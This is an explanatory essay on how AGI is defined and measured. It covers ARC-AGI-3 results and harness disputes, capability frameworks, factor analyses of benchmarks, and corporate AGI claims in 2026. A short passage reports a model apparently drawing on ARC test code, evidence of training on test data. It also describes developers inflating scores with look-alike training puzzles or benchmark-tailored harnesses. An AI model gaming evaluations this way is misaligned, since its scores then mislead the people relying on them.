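Chollet's formula doesn't imply that a more intelligent system is also a more general one, although *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) concludes that it does. The formula averages over tasks, so a system that scored 3 on half of them and 0 on the rest would rate as more intelligent than one that scored 1 on all of them. Universal intelligence has the same weakness. Requiring a minimum score on every task would reduce it, but would add a condition to both definitions.

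Learning speed may not be all we mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, suggests that it is one manifestation of a broader idea. Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficient use of computing power out of their definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they write, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But Chollet's formula counts information rather than computing power, and universal intelligence also gives credit for learning quickly from data, so the two definitions are closer on this point than they first appear.

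### Testing the idea with ARC-AGI

Chollet's 2019 paper came with a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. By November 2026, the best models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize.

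High scores on these puzzles do not necessarily come from quick learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' code for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on ARC data. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which leaves it much less to work out during the test.

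ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few possible actions, and must discover both how the game works and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, and limited the knowledge a player needs to basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. They keep 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made those different from the public ones.

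A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For each level, the scorer divides the human action count by the model's and squares the result. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The scorer caps the credit for beating people and gives later levels more weight. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking carries no penalty.

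The human baseline is the median among people who finished the level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them solved it completely. The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games in this sense, which doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them.

Scores went from almost nothing to the maximum within about eight months:

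| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Test setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models | 0.50% | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Adapted |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Apparently adapted |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Apparently adapted |
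| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Apparently adapted |

In a game with five levels, finishing only the introductory level at human speed gives a score of about 6.7%. The models of March 2026 therefore rarely finished even that level efficiently.

The setups differ in the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. At first the foundation allowed no special harness in its official results. This was reasonable because a harness can improve a model's skill at particular games without improving its general ability. With a harness built by researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

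OpenAI objected after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the company pointed out that commercial developers adapt their harnesses to each model's features. Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark were off limits but general settings available to every customer were fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

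ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra with both a standard and an adapted harness. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's results table does not give the setup for the November scores, but its 99.95% score for GPT-6 matches the adapted run.

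The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts the two September scores and notes that OpenAI used the higher one to declare an AGI era. The headline overstates the harness's role, because the adapted harness manages the model's memory but the model still has to work out each game. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted harness, while its scores in the standard setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort. This suggests its main difficulty in the standard setup was keeping track of what it had learned.

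Human players remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison. The foundation still thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness. On either view, the change since March is large. In an adapted run, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation found that once the leading models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models could finish the games.

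### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of Chollet's formula. Its action count reflects how much experience a model needs during a game, but not the knowledge the model brings from training. Chollet wrote in 2019 that this kind of test should not be used for systems with more built-in knowledge than people are born with, which would seem to exclude every large language model. The formula makes some allowance for these models because it hardly penalises knowledge that is irrelevant to the task. However, outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so it is hard for them to judge how much of a model's training is relevant to the games.

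This makes the public games a poor guide. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists a self-reported score of about 99.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the public set, compared with 35% in ARC Prize's results. The foundation itself released a very narrow program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

Specialised systems have also made some progress on games they had not seen. In a 2025 preview competition, a small neural network came first with 12.58% on three hidden games. It was trained only to predict which actions would change the screen, which shows that a modest score can come from a better kind of trial and error. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports that by November 2026 a purpose-built system had reached 16.53 on the hidden competition set. That system had to run offline on a single graphics chip within nine hours, so its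 score is not directly comparable with those of the leading general models.

ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this when Astra saturated it. Unlike much of ordinary life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Failing at the games is evidence that a system does not meet this definition, but success at a finite set of games could not show that it can learn *any* human skill.

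## Generality as matching the range of human abilities

The games in ARC-AGI-3 test only a few human skills. Other researchers compare AI systems with people on each of a wide range of human abilities. They disagree about which abilities to include and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

### Levels of AGI

An influential version of this definition comes from Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which treats performance and generality as separate dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

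| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculators, compilers | People doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; language models at short essays and simple coding | None yet |
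| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

The examples date from 2023, and a September 2025 revision kept them. The narrow column covers clearly defined tasks or sets of tasks. A system in the general column must have a wide range of non-physical abilities, including the ability to learn new skills.

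From Level 2 up, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they compare a program that writes English with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some of them.

Morris and colleagues describe the placements as approximate, and a few are odd. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, a much lower standard than beating 90% of skilled illustrators. They put calculators at Level 0, although calculators beat everyone at arithmetic.

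The table by Morris and colleagues puts AlphaFold in the narrow column and Competent AGI in the general column. Its rows measure quality and its columns measure range, so better protein predictions could never move AlphaFold into the general column. Under this scheme, a system that is superhuman at one task and useless at everything else cannot be an AGI. This follows from how the table is drawn and is not evidence about what machines can be built.

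The table also doesn't classify systems by their goals. If the paperclip machine outperforms everyone at most cognitive tasks, it is a superintelligence, whatever it uses those abilities for. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately too. An AGI in their sense doesn't need goals of its own, and people could use it only as a tool, with a human directing every step.

Language models appear in both columns because they are rated Competent at a few tasks and Emerging across most. A cell describes a system's performance on a particular set of tasks, so one system can occupy several cells.

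The framework doesn't specify which tasks count, how many a system must pass, or whether some are compulsory. Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. But they also write that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 95 tasks out of 100 but fails five that nearly everyone can do would probably reach the pass mark and still be ruled out by those five failures.

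### Degrees of generality

With only two columns, the table puts a program that plays one game in the same category as a car that can drive itself around a city. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that we need to know *how* general a system is to forecast its effects. They propose five levels above zero:

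| Level | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, without being able to transfer to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work across domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Work across most domains of human cognitive tasks | None given |
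| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task in every domain | None given |

The extra levels separate cases that the Levels of AGI table groups together as narrow. For example, each finished AlphaZero network plays one game, which is G.1, but the training method works for several, which looks like G.2. At the other end of the scale, G.5 requires more than any individual person can do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's finer scale doesn't specify how well a system must perform. They speak of "mastery" or operating "successfully", whereas Morris and colleagues compare the system with a percentile of people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such criteria, also distinguishes a minimum level of performance from the number and diversity of tasks mastered. The two approaches are easy to combine, because a system's breadth depends on the standard we set. A chatbot might cover most domains at the level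 of an unskilled person and only two or three at the level of an expert.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate AI agents on the complexity of their goals and on their "efficacy", meaning how much an agent can affect its environment and how real that environment is. These ratings correspond loosely to narrowness of goal and of reach, and they do not always rise with generality. Waymo's car scores below ChatGPT-3.5 on generality but above it on goal complexity and efficacy, since it has to balance safety, speed and comfort while driving in real traffic.

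The second-highest level on the scale of goal complexity requires an agent to break a complex goal into many subgoals and balance them. The paperclip machine does this, and the scale does not count final goals. Only the top level requires an agent to generate its own goal structures.

### An AGI score out of 100

Neither set of levels comes with an agreed list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the psychology of human intelligence. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's.

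Hendrycks and colleagues based their list on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarises about a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six that are physical or sensory and built ten domains from the rest.

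Each domain is worth ten points:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

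These scores are out of date, and newer ones are hard to find. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although newer OpenAI models were available. Part of the reason may be that the definition specifies many small tasks but doesn't provide a dataset to run, so testers have to assess the tasks by hand or choose the best existing benchmark for each.

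Hendrycks and colleagues call GPT-5's profile "jagged", or very uneven. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns from new experience. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain that models like GPT-5 stop learning once their training ends. This can be hard to notice in a long conversation, because the model still has access to everything in it, but each new session starts from scratch. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, thought that fixing this would take a breakthrough, while ordinary engineering could probably close the other gaps.

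The ten domains are less separate than they appear in the table. Most of the reasoning points GPT-5 lost were on visual puzzles, and Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on one visual IQ test when they received the problems as text. GPT-5 also lost points for visual working memory and for speed on visual tasks. Weak vision therefore lowered its score in these three domains as well as in the visual domain, so weighting all domains equally can count one weakness several times.

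Hendrycks and colleagues set a lower standard than the Levels of AGI table. They require a system to match what one well-educated person can typically do, and they leave out specialised professional knowledge. A Competent AGI in the table has to match the median *skilled* adult on most cognitive tasks, and nobody is at once a median lawyer, chemist and translator. A system could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and still fall short of Competent AGI.

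A long list of domains also guards against a convenient choice of tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues fixed the domains in advance, so a system cannot pass by excelling on a favourable subset. Their definition requires a system to cover the domains but, unlike Chollet's, does not require it to carry its skills over to new conditions. Some of the tasks do, however, test learning and adaptation.

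### The trouble with averages

Since each domain has a maximum of ten points, superhuman ability adds nothing extra to the score. A machine that could prove any theorem but do nothing else would score at most 10%. This limit prevents the result we saw with universal intelligence, where a specialist outscored a generalist by excelling in a single environment.

However, strength in several domains can still hide failure in others. A system that scores 100% in five domains and 0% in the other five has the same 50% average as one that scores 50% in all ten, even though the first might reason superbly but be unable to remember or see anything. Real models show a milder form of this problem. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several abilities, found that models with similar overall scores had visibly different profiles across seven categories.

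Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore replaces the plain average with a family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores, the formula is:

score at p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives the weak domains more influence. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root. At −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati calculates the score for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

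| System | Plain average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains at 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Five domains at 100%, five at 0% | 50% | About 0% | About 12% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |

Fourati gives GPT-5 a plain average of 58%, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues do. The larger difference is in GPT-5's estimated progress toward AGI, which falls from more than halfway to about a quarter of the way.

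That drop depends heavily on GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores were, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive value. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, its geometric mean would have been about 39% instead of 16%. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% on memory storage. Its plain average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its score on Fourati's measure would be about 55%, compared with GPT-5's 24%.

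The measure is meant to be somewhat sensitive in this way, since a mind that retains nothing is badly limited. But the measure requires much more precise scores near zero than current tests provide.

Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because it is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% or 18% depending on the version of the model. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things, and because the best models have since come close to full marks on ARC-AGI-2, which makes it a poor measure of overall progress towards AGI. Fourati applied the formula to later models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but used 17 ordinary benchmarks instead of the ten domains.

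The choice of average affects how close a system is to AGI more than whether it is one. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term for a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every domain under any of these averages. With a lower threshold, a system could qualify despite a weak domain. For example, it could score above 95% on the arithmetic mean with full marks in nine domains and barely more than half marks in the tenth. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and expressed more confidence in that forecast in a later note to Khoja and Hiscott's article because of newer models.

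### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework avoids averaging across abilities altogether. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and compare a system with people on each:

- **Eight basic faculties:** perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning.
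- **Two composite faculties:** problem solving and social cognition, each of which combines several of the others.

For each faculty, testers would calculate the share of a human sample that the system outperforms. The sample would be adults with at least a secondary education, chosen to represent the population. The result would be a profile such as "better than 80% of people at reasoning and 30% at learning", with no overall score. Falling below the human range in even one faculty would show that the system lacks the generality of human intelligence.

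Burnell and colleagues distinguish systems that beat the median person on all ten faculties from those that reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Most people would fail even the first standard. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. The true share is probably larger, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

The framework does not list speed as a faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware and networks, but it recommends measuring speed separately across all ten faculties. It also separates what a system can do from its *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do, such as taking risks or following human values. The paperclip machine's pursuit of paperclips would be a propensity, and the machine could score high on all ten faculties.

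The profile is so far a plan for measurement. The paper illustrates it with imaginary systems and acknowledges that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. A list based on human abilities also misses abilities that people lack. The paper mentions sensing with lasers, and treats reading text directly, without seeing it, as a special case with no exact human equivalent.

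### Testing the model or the whole system

A modern AI product may combine a trained network with standing instructions, a web browser, a calculator or access to other AI systems. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole product, for two reasons. Companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together, so outsiders may be unable to test the network separately. And even if they could, the results would not show how the product behaves in use.

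Krakauer (2026) similarly argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that testing a tool-using model without its tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down.

But tools can change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system must answer unaided, and search skills if it can look the answer up. Burnell and colleagues accept that testers will have to settle this case by case. They also concede that the same network will seem more intelligent with better software around it, an issue that also arises in the dispute over harnesses for ARC-AGI-3.

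When the whole system is tested, it can also achieve breadth by combining narrow programs. Suppose a chatbot that plays chess badly passes every position to Stockfish and reports the move it returns. Together they are superhuman at chess, though neither has learned anything new. With enough specialist programs attached, the system could cover a long list of known tasks, but it would still need some general ability to choose the right program and to handle tasks that none of them fits.

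### "General" as a statistical factor

Psychologists also use "general" to describe a pattern of correlations across many people's test scores, rather than the number of things any one person can do. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single factor, *g*, underlies this.

Researchers usually measure the pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. This sum, called the first component, would account for about 20% of the variation if five tests were unrelated and all of it if they were perfectly correlated. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60%.

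Krakauer applied the method to AI, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. His data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, though 58% of the scores are missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. Among those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation.

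Much of this could come from the fact that newer models are better at everything. Here is an invented example with two models a year:

| Year | Model | Coding score | History score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | B | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | C | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | D | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | E | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | F | 90 | 80 |

Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at history. Across all six models, however, the correlation between the two scores is 0.92, and the first principal component accounts for 96% of the variation. This strong general factor appears because both scores rise over the years, despite the trade-off within each year.

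To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model's score fell above or below that line. The first component then accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90%. So progress over time had inflated the figure, but models that scored unusually well for their date on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others.

A much larger study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), as Krakauer reports it, found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. The larger sample probably makes this the safer figure to quote, although the two percentages are not strictly comparable because the tests and statistical methods differ. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor "achievement" rather than intelligence. The same pattern could arise because developers train their models on overlapping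 text and try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks.

Krakauer's title refers to a decline that appears when he divides the models by release date and uses four benchmarks:

| Period | Number of models | Variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

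He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers moved from making models bigger to adding step-by-step reasoning, tools and extra training in code. That may be right, but the last figure comes from four models, too few for his significance test. When he pools the models from all periods, the first component stays above 90%. The benchmarks were also getting too easy. Once every leading model scores over 90% on a test, the small differences between them are partly noise, which weakens correlations even without specialisation.

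Krakauer also reports that most benchmarks become negatively correlated once he removes the general factor, and concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But most of the negative correlation is a mathematical result of removing the factor. When five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, each model's remaining scores sum to nearly zero, so a model that is above zero on one test has to be below zero on another. The average correlation between the remaining scores should then be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. Which tests group together is more informative. Competition mathematics groups with advanced science, and school arithmetic with coding.

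Even a well-measured general factor would not show whether any of the models is an AGI. A hundred programs that could play only chess, draughts and Go would all be narrow, but they would show a strong general factor if some searched much further ahead than others, because those programs would win more at all three games. A hundred systems that all got full marks on every test of human ability would show no general factor, because their scores would not vary and so could not be correlated.

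## How companies, researchers and governments use the term AGI

Most people who use the term "AGI" in public don't define it with a score or a formula, so we have to infer from their wording which systems they would count. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do.

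That gives eight combinations. Going by their wording, the main definitions fit in as follows:

| Which tasks count | The system can do them | The system can learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Wang and Goertzel's "potential to solve any problem in any domain" |
| Anything important | None of the main definitions | "Superhuman adaptable intelligence", which Goldfeder and colleagues propose as a replacement for AGI |
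| Anything humans can do | Hendrycks and colleagues | ARC Prize |
| Important things humans can do | OpenAI's charter; Gubrud | Chollet |

Some definitions could be classed under either performance or learning. Morris and colleagues mostly measure what a system can do, but they also require it to be able to learn new skills. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's success across many environments, but no agent could succeed in so many without learning about each one.

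The choice of column can change whether a machine counts as AGI. A robot that knew nothing about plumbing, law or cooking, but could master each in a week, would fail most tests of what it can do but pass most tests of what it can learn. Neither of the two questions concerns a system's goals, so a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could qualify in most of the boxes.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, think the existing definitions fail. They want a definition of AGI to be achievable, measurable and consistent, where "consistent" means that any system that meets the definition really is general. They reject universal intelligence as unachievable because no system with finite resources could do well in every environment a computer can simulate. They reject the human-based definitions as inconsistent because they do not think human intelligence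 is general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who they say is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not hard to write a program that plays much better.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that brains are extremely general, because with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

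Both sides seem right about the facts. Calling people general is inconsistent only if "general" is an absolute term, and Goertzel suggests it is a relative one. The objection to universal intelligence is also weaker than it looks, because Legg and Hutter offer a scale with no minimum score, so nobody has to build a machine that does well in every environment.

### OpenAI's definition and its contract with Microsoft

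OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such work is only part of what people can do, and what counts as economically valuable changes with wages, laws and customs. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks why economic value should be the threshold for general intelligence. She objects that this threshold puts productivity above care, ethical judgement and social knowledge.

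The word "most" is also unclear, because the charter does not specify how to count work. Suppose an economy has 100 occupations, and AI outperforms people in 60 of them that together account for a third of all hours worked. AI would then outperform people in most occupations, but not in the work that takes up most of the hours.

The word "systems" is also ambiguous. If 60 separate programs each handled one of those occupations, together they might satisfy the charter even though each was narrow. A single system that could do all 60 jobs but needed a person to direct each step would be much more general, yet it would not meet the charter's definition because it was not autonomous. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize the definition for covering only a subset of tasks and for being impossible to assess, since testers would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks. They list the charter's wording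 twice, once mistakenly crediting it to Morris and colleagues.

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and for several years their agreement would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract like that needs a more concrete test than the charter provides. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

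This test is at least measurable, but it does not measure generality. A program that only traded shares could pass it if it traded well enough. A highly general assistant could fail if competition from similar products kept its profits down.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was otherwise due to end after 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would have continued through 2032, even for models built after AGI. A joint statement in February 2026 confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

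Two months later the clause was apparently gone. The terms that Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April do not mention AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported the same. The rate is still 20% of revenue, according to a source cited by Quartz (2026). Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

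### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the new contract. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to date the creation of AGI to "about this time", perhaps to this model, and thought Astra's skill at operating a computer was particularly important. He was more direct in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

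Under the October 2025 terms, an official declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel, but Brockman's remarks were not an official declaration. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads them as a claim about history, comparable to saying that the smartphone era began with a phone that lacked most of today's features. That seems a fair reading, but such a claim is hard to check until people can look back on 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

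Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in a post on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. He also promised 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

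Huang had also said "We've achieved AGI" in March, when Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that no one could agree on what AGI meant. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reported that he also told investors during the summer that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived "for certain tasks". Most researchers call an AI narrow if it can do only certain tasks.

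The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. Huang has one, since Nvidia sells AI chips. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the general point that a standard is less fit for public use when its author profits from the verdict, though this does not make the standard false.

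On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) had called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He accepted that it builds explicit models of how an unfamiliar game works, and thought the key question was how robust that ability is. He expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

At the end of 2024 Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would manage at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing a Pulitzer-calibre book. On 3 September Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

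Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses critics like Marcus of raising the standard for AGI as systems improve. Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires the abilities of one well-educated adult, but several tasks in his bet look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint has some merit. Hardly any well-educated adults could win a Pulitzer Prize, so failing at that task is no evidence that a system falls short of them, though failing to follow a film would be.

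Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra was AGI because he was sure an eight-year-old could do trivial things that it can't, he told Information Age. Failing such tasks would rule out AGI only if the definition requires them. Johnson did not accept that Astra was AGI either, but her reason was that no definition is stable enough to judge it by.

### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

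The AGI Society, which is linked to the AGI conferences, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* on 10 September 2026. The society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed, and found that none of these tests is generally accepted.

These tests require very different abilities. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. In the coffee test, from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, it has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. In Nils Nilsson's employment test, it has to be able to do the jobs people are paid for. A chatbot could pass the imitation game without being able to attempt the coffee test.

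Astra's benchmark results were uneven. It nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup and scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had tested it on some other abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

The society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of several. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. Generating such a proof would be evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not of Astra's abilities. The plural "systems" in OpenAI's charter requires the same distinction between one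 system and several.

Some researchers think AGI already exists. In a comment in Nature in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued that AI already had human-level intelligence. In their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability, but not a humanlike mind. It also doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person is good at everything.

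Goldfeder and colleagues object that ability with language is not enough, and cite the coffee test, which involves making coffee in a strange kitchen. This requires both physical movement and the ability to adapt to unfamiliar surroundings. A chef who becomes paralysed is no less intelligent, so only the need to adapt counts against Chen and colleagues' position, and researchers can test for that without a robot.

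People who reach opposing verdicts on Astra are often judging it by different parts of the two-axis map. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet, and would learn much better than people do from far less reading. No amount of success at existing tasks would answer that objection. Goertzel's complaint is about what the system can do. He has been using Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

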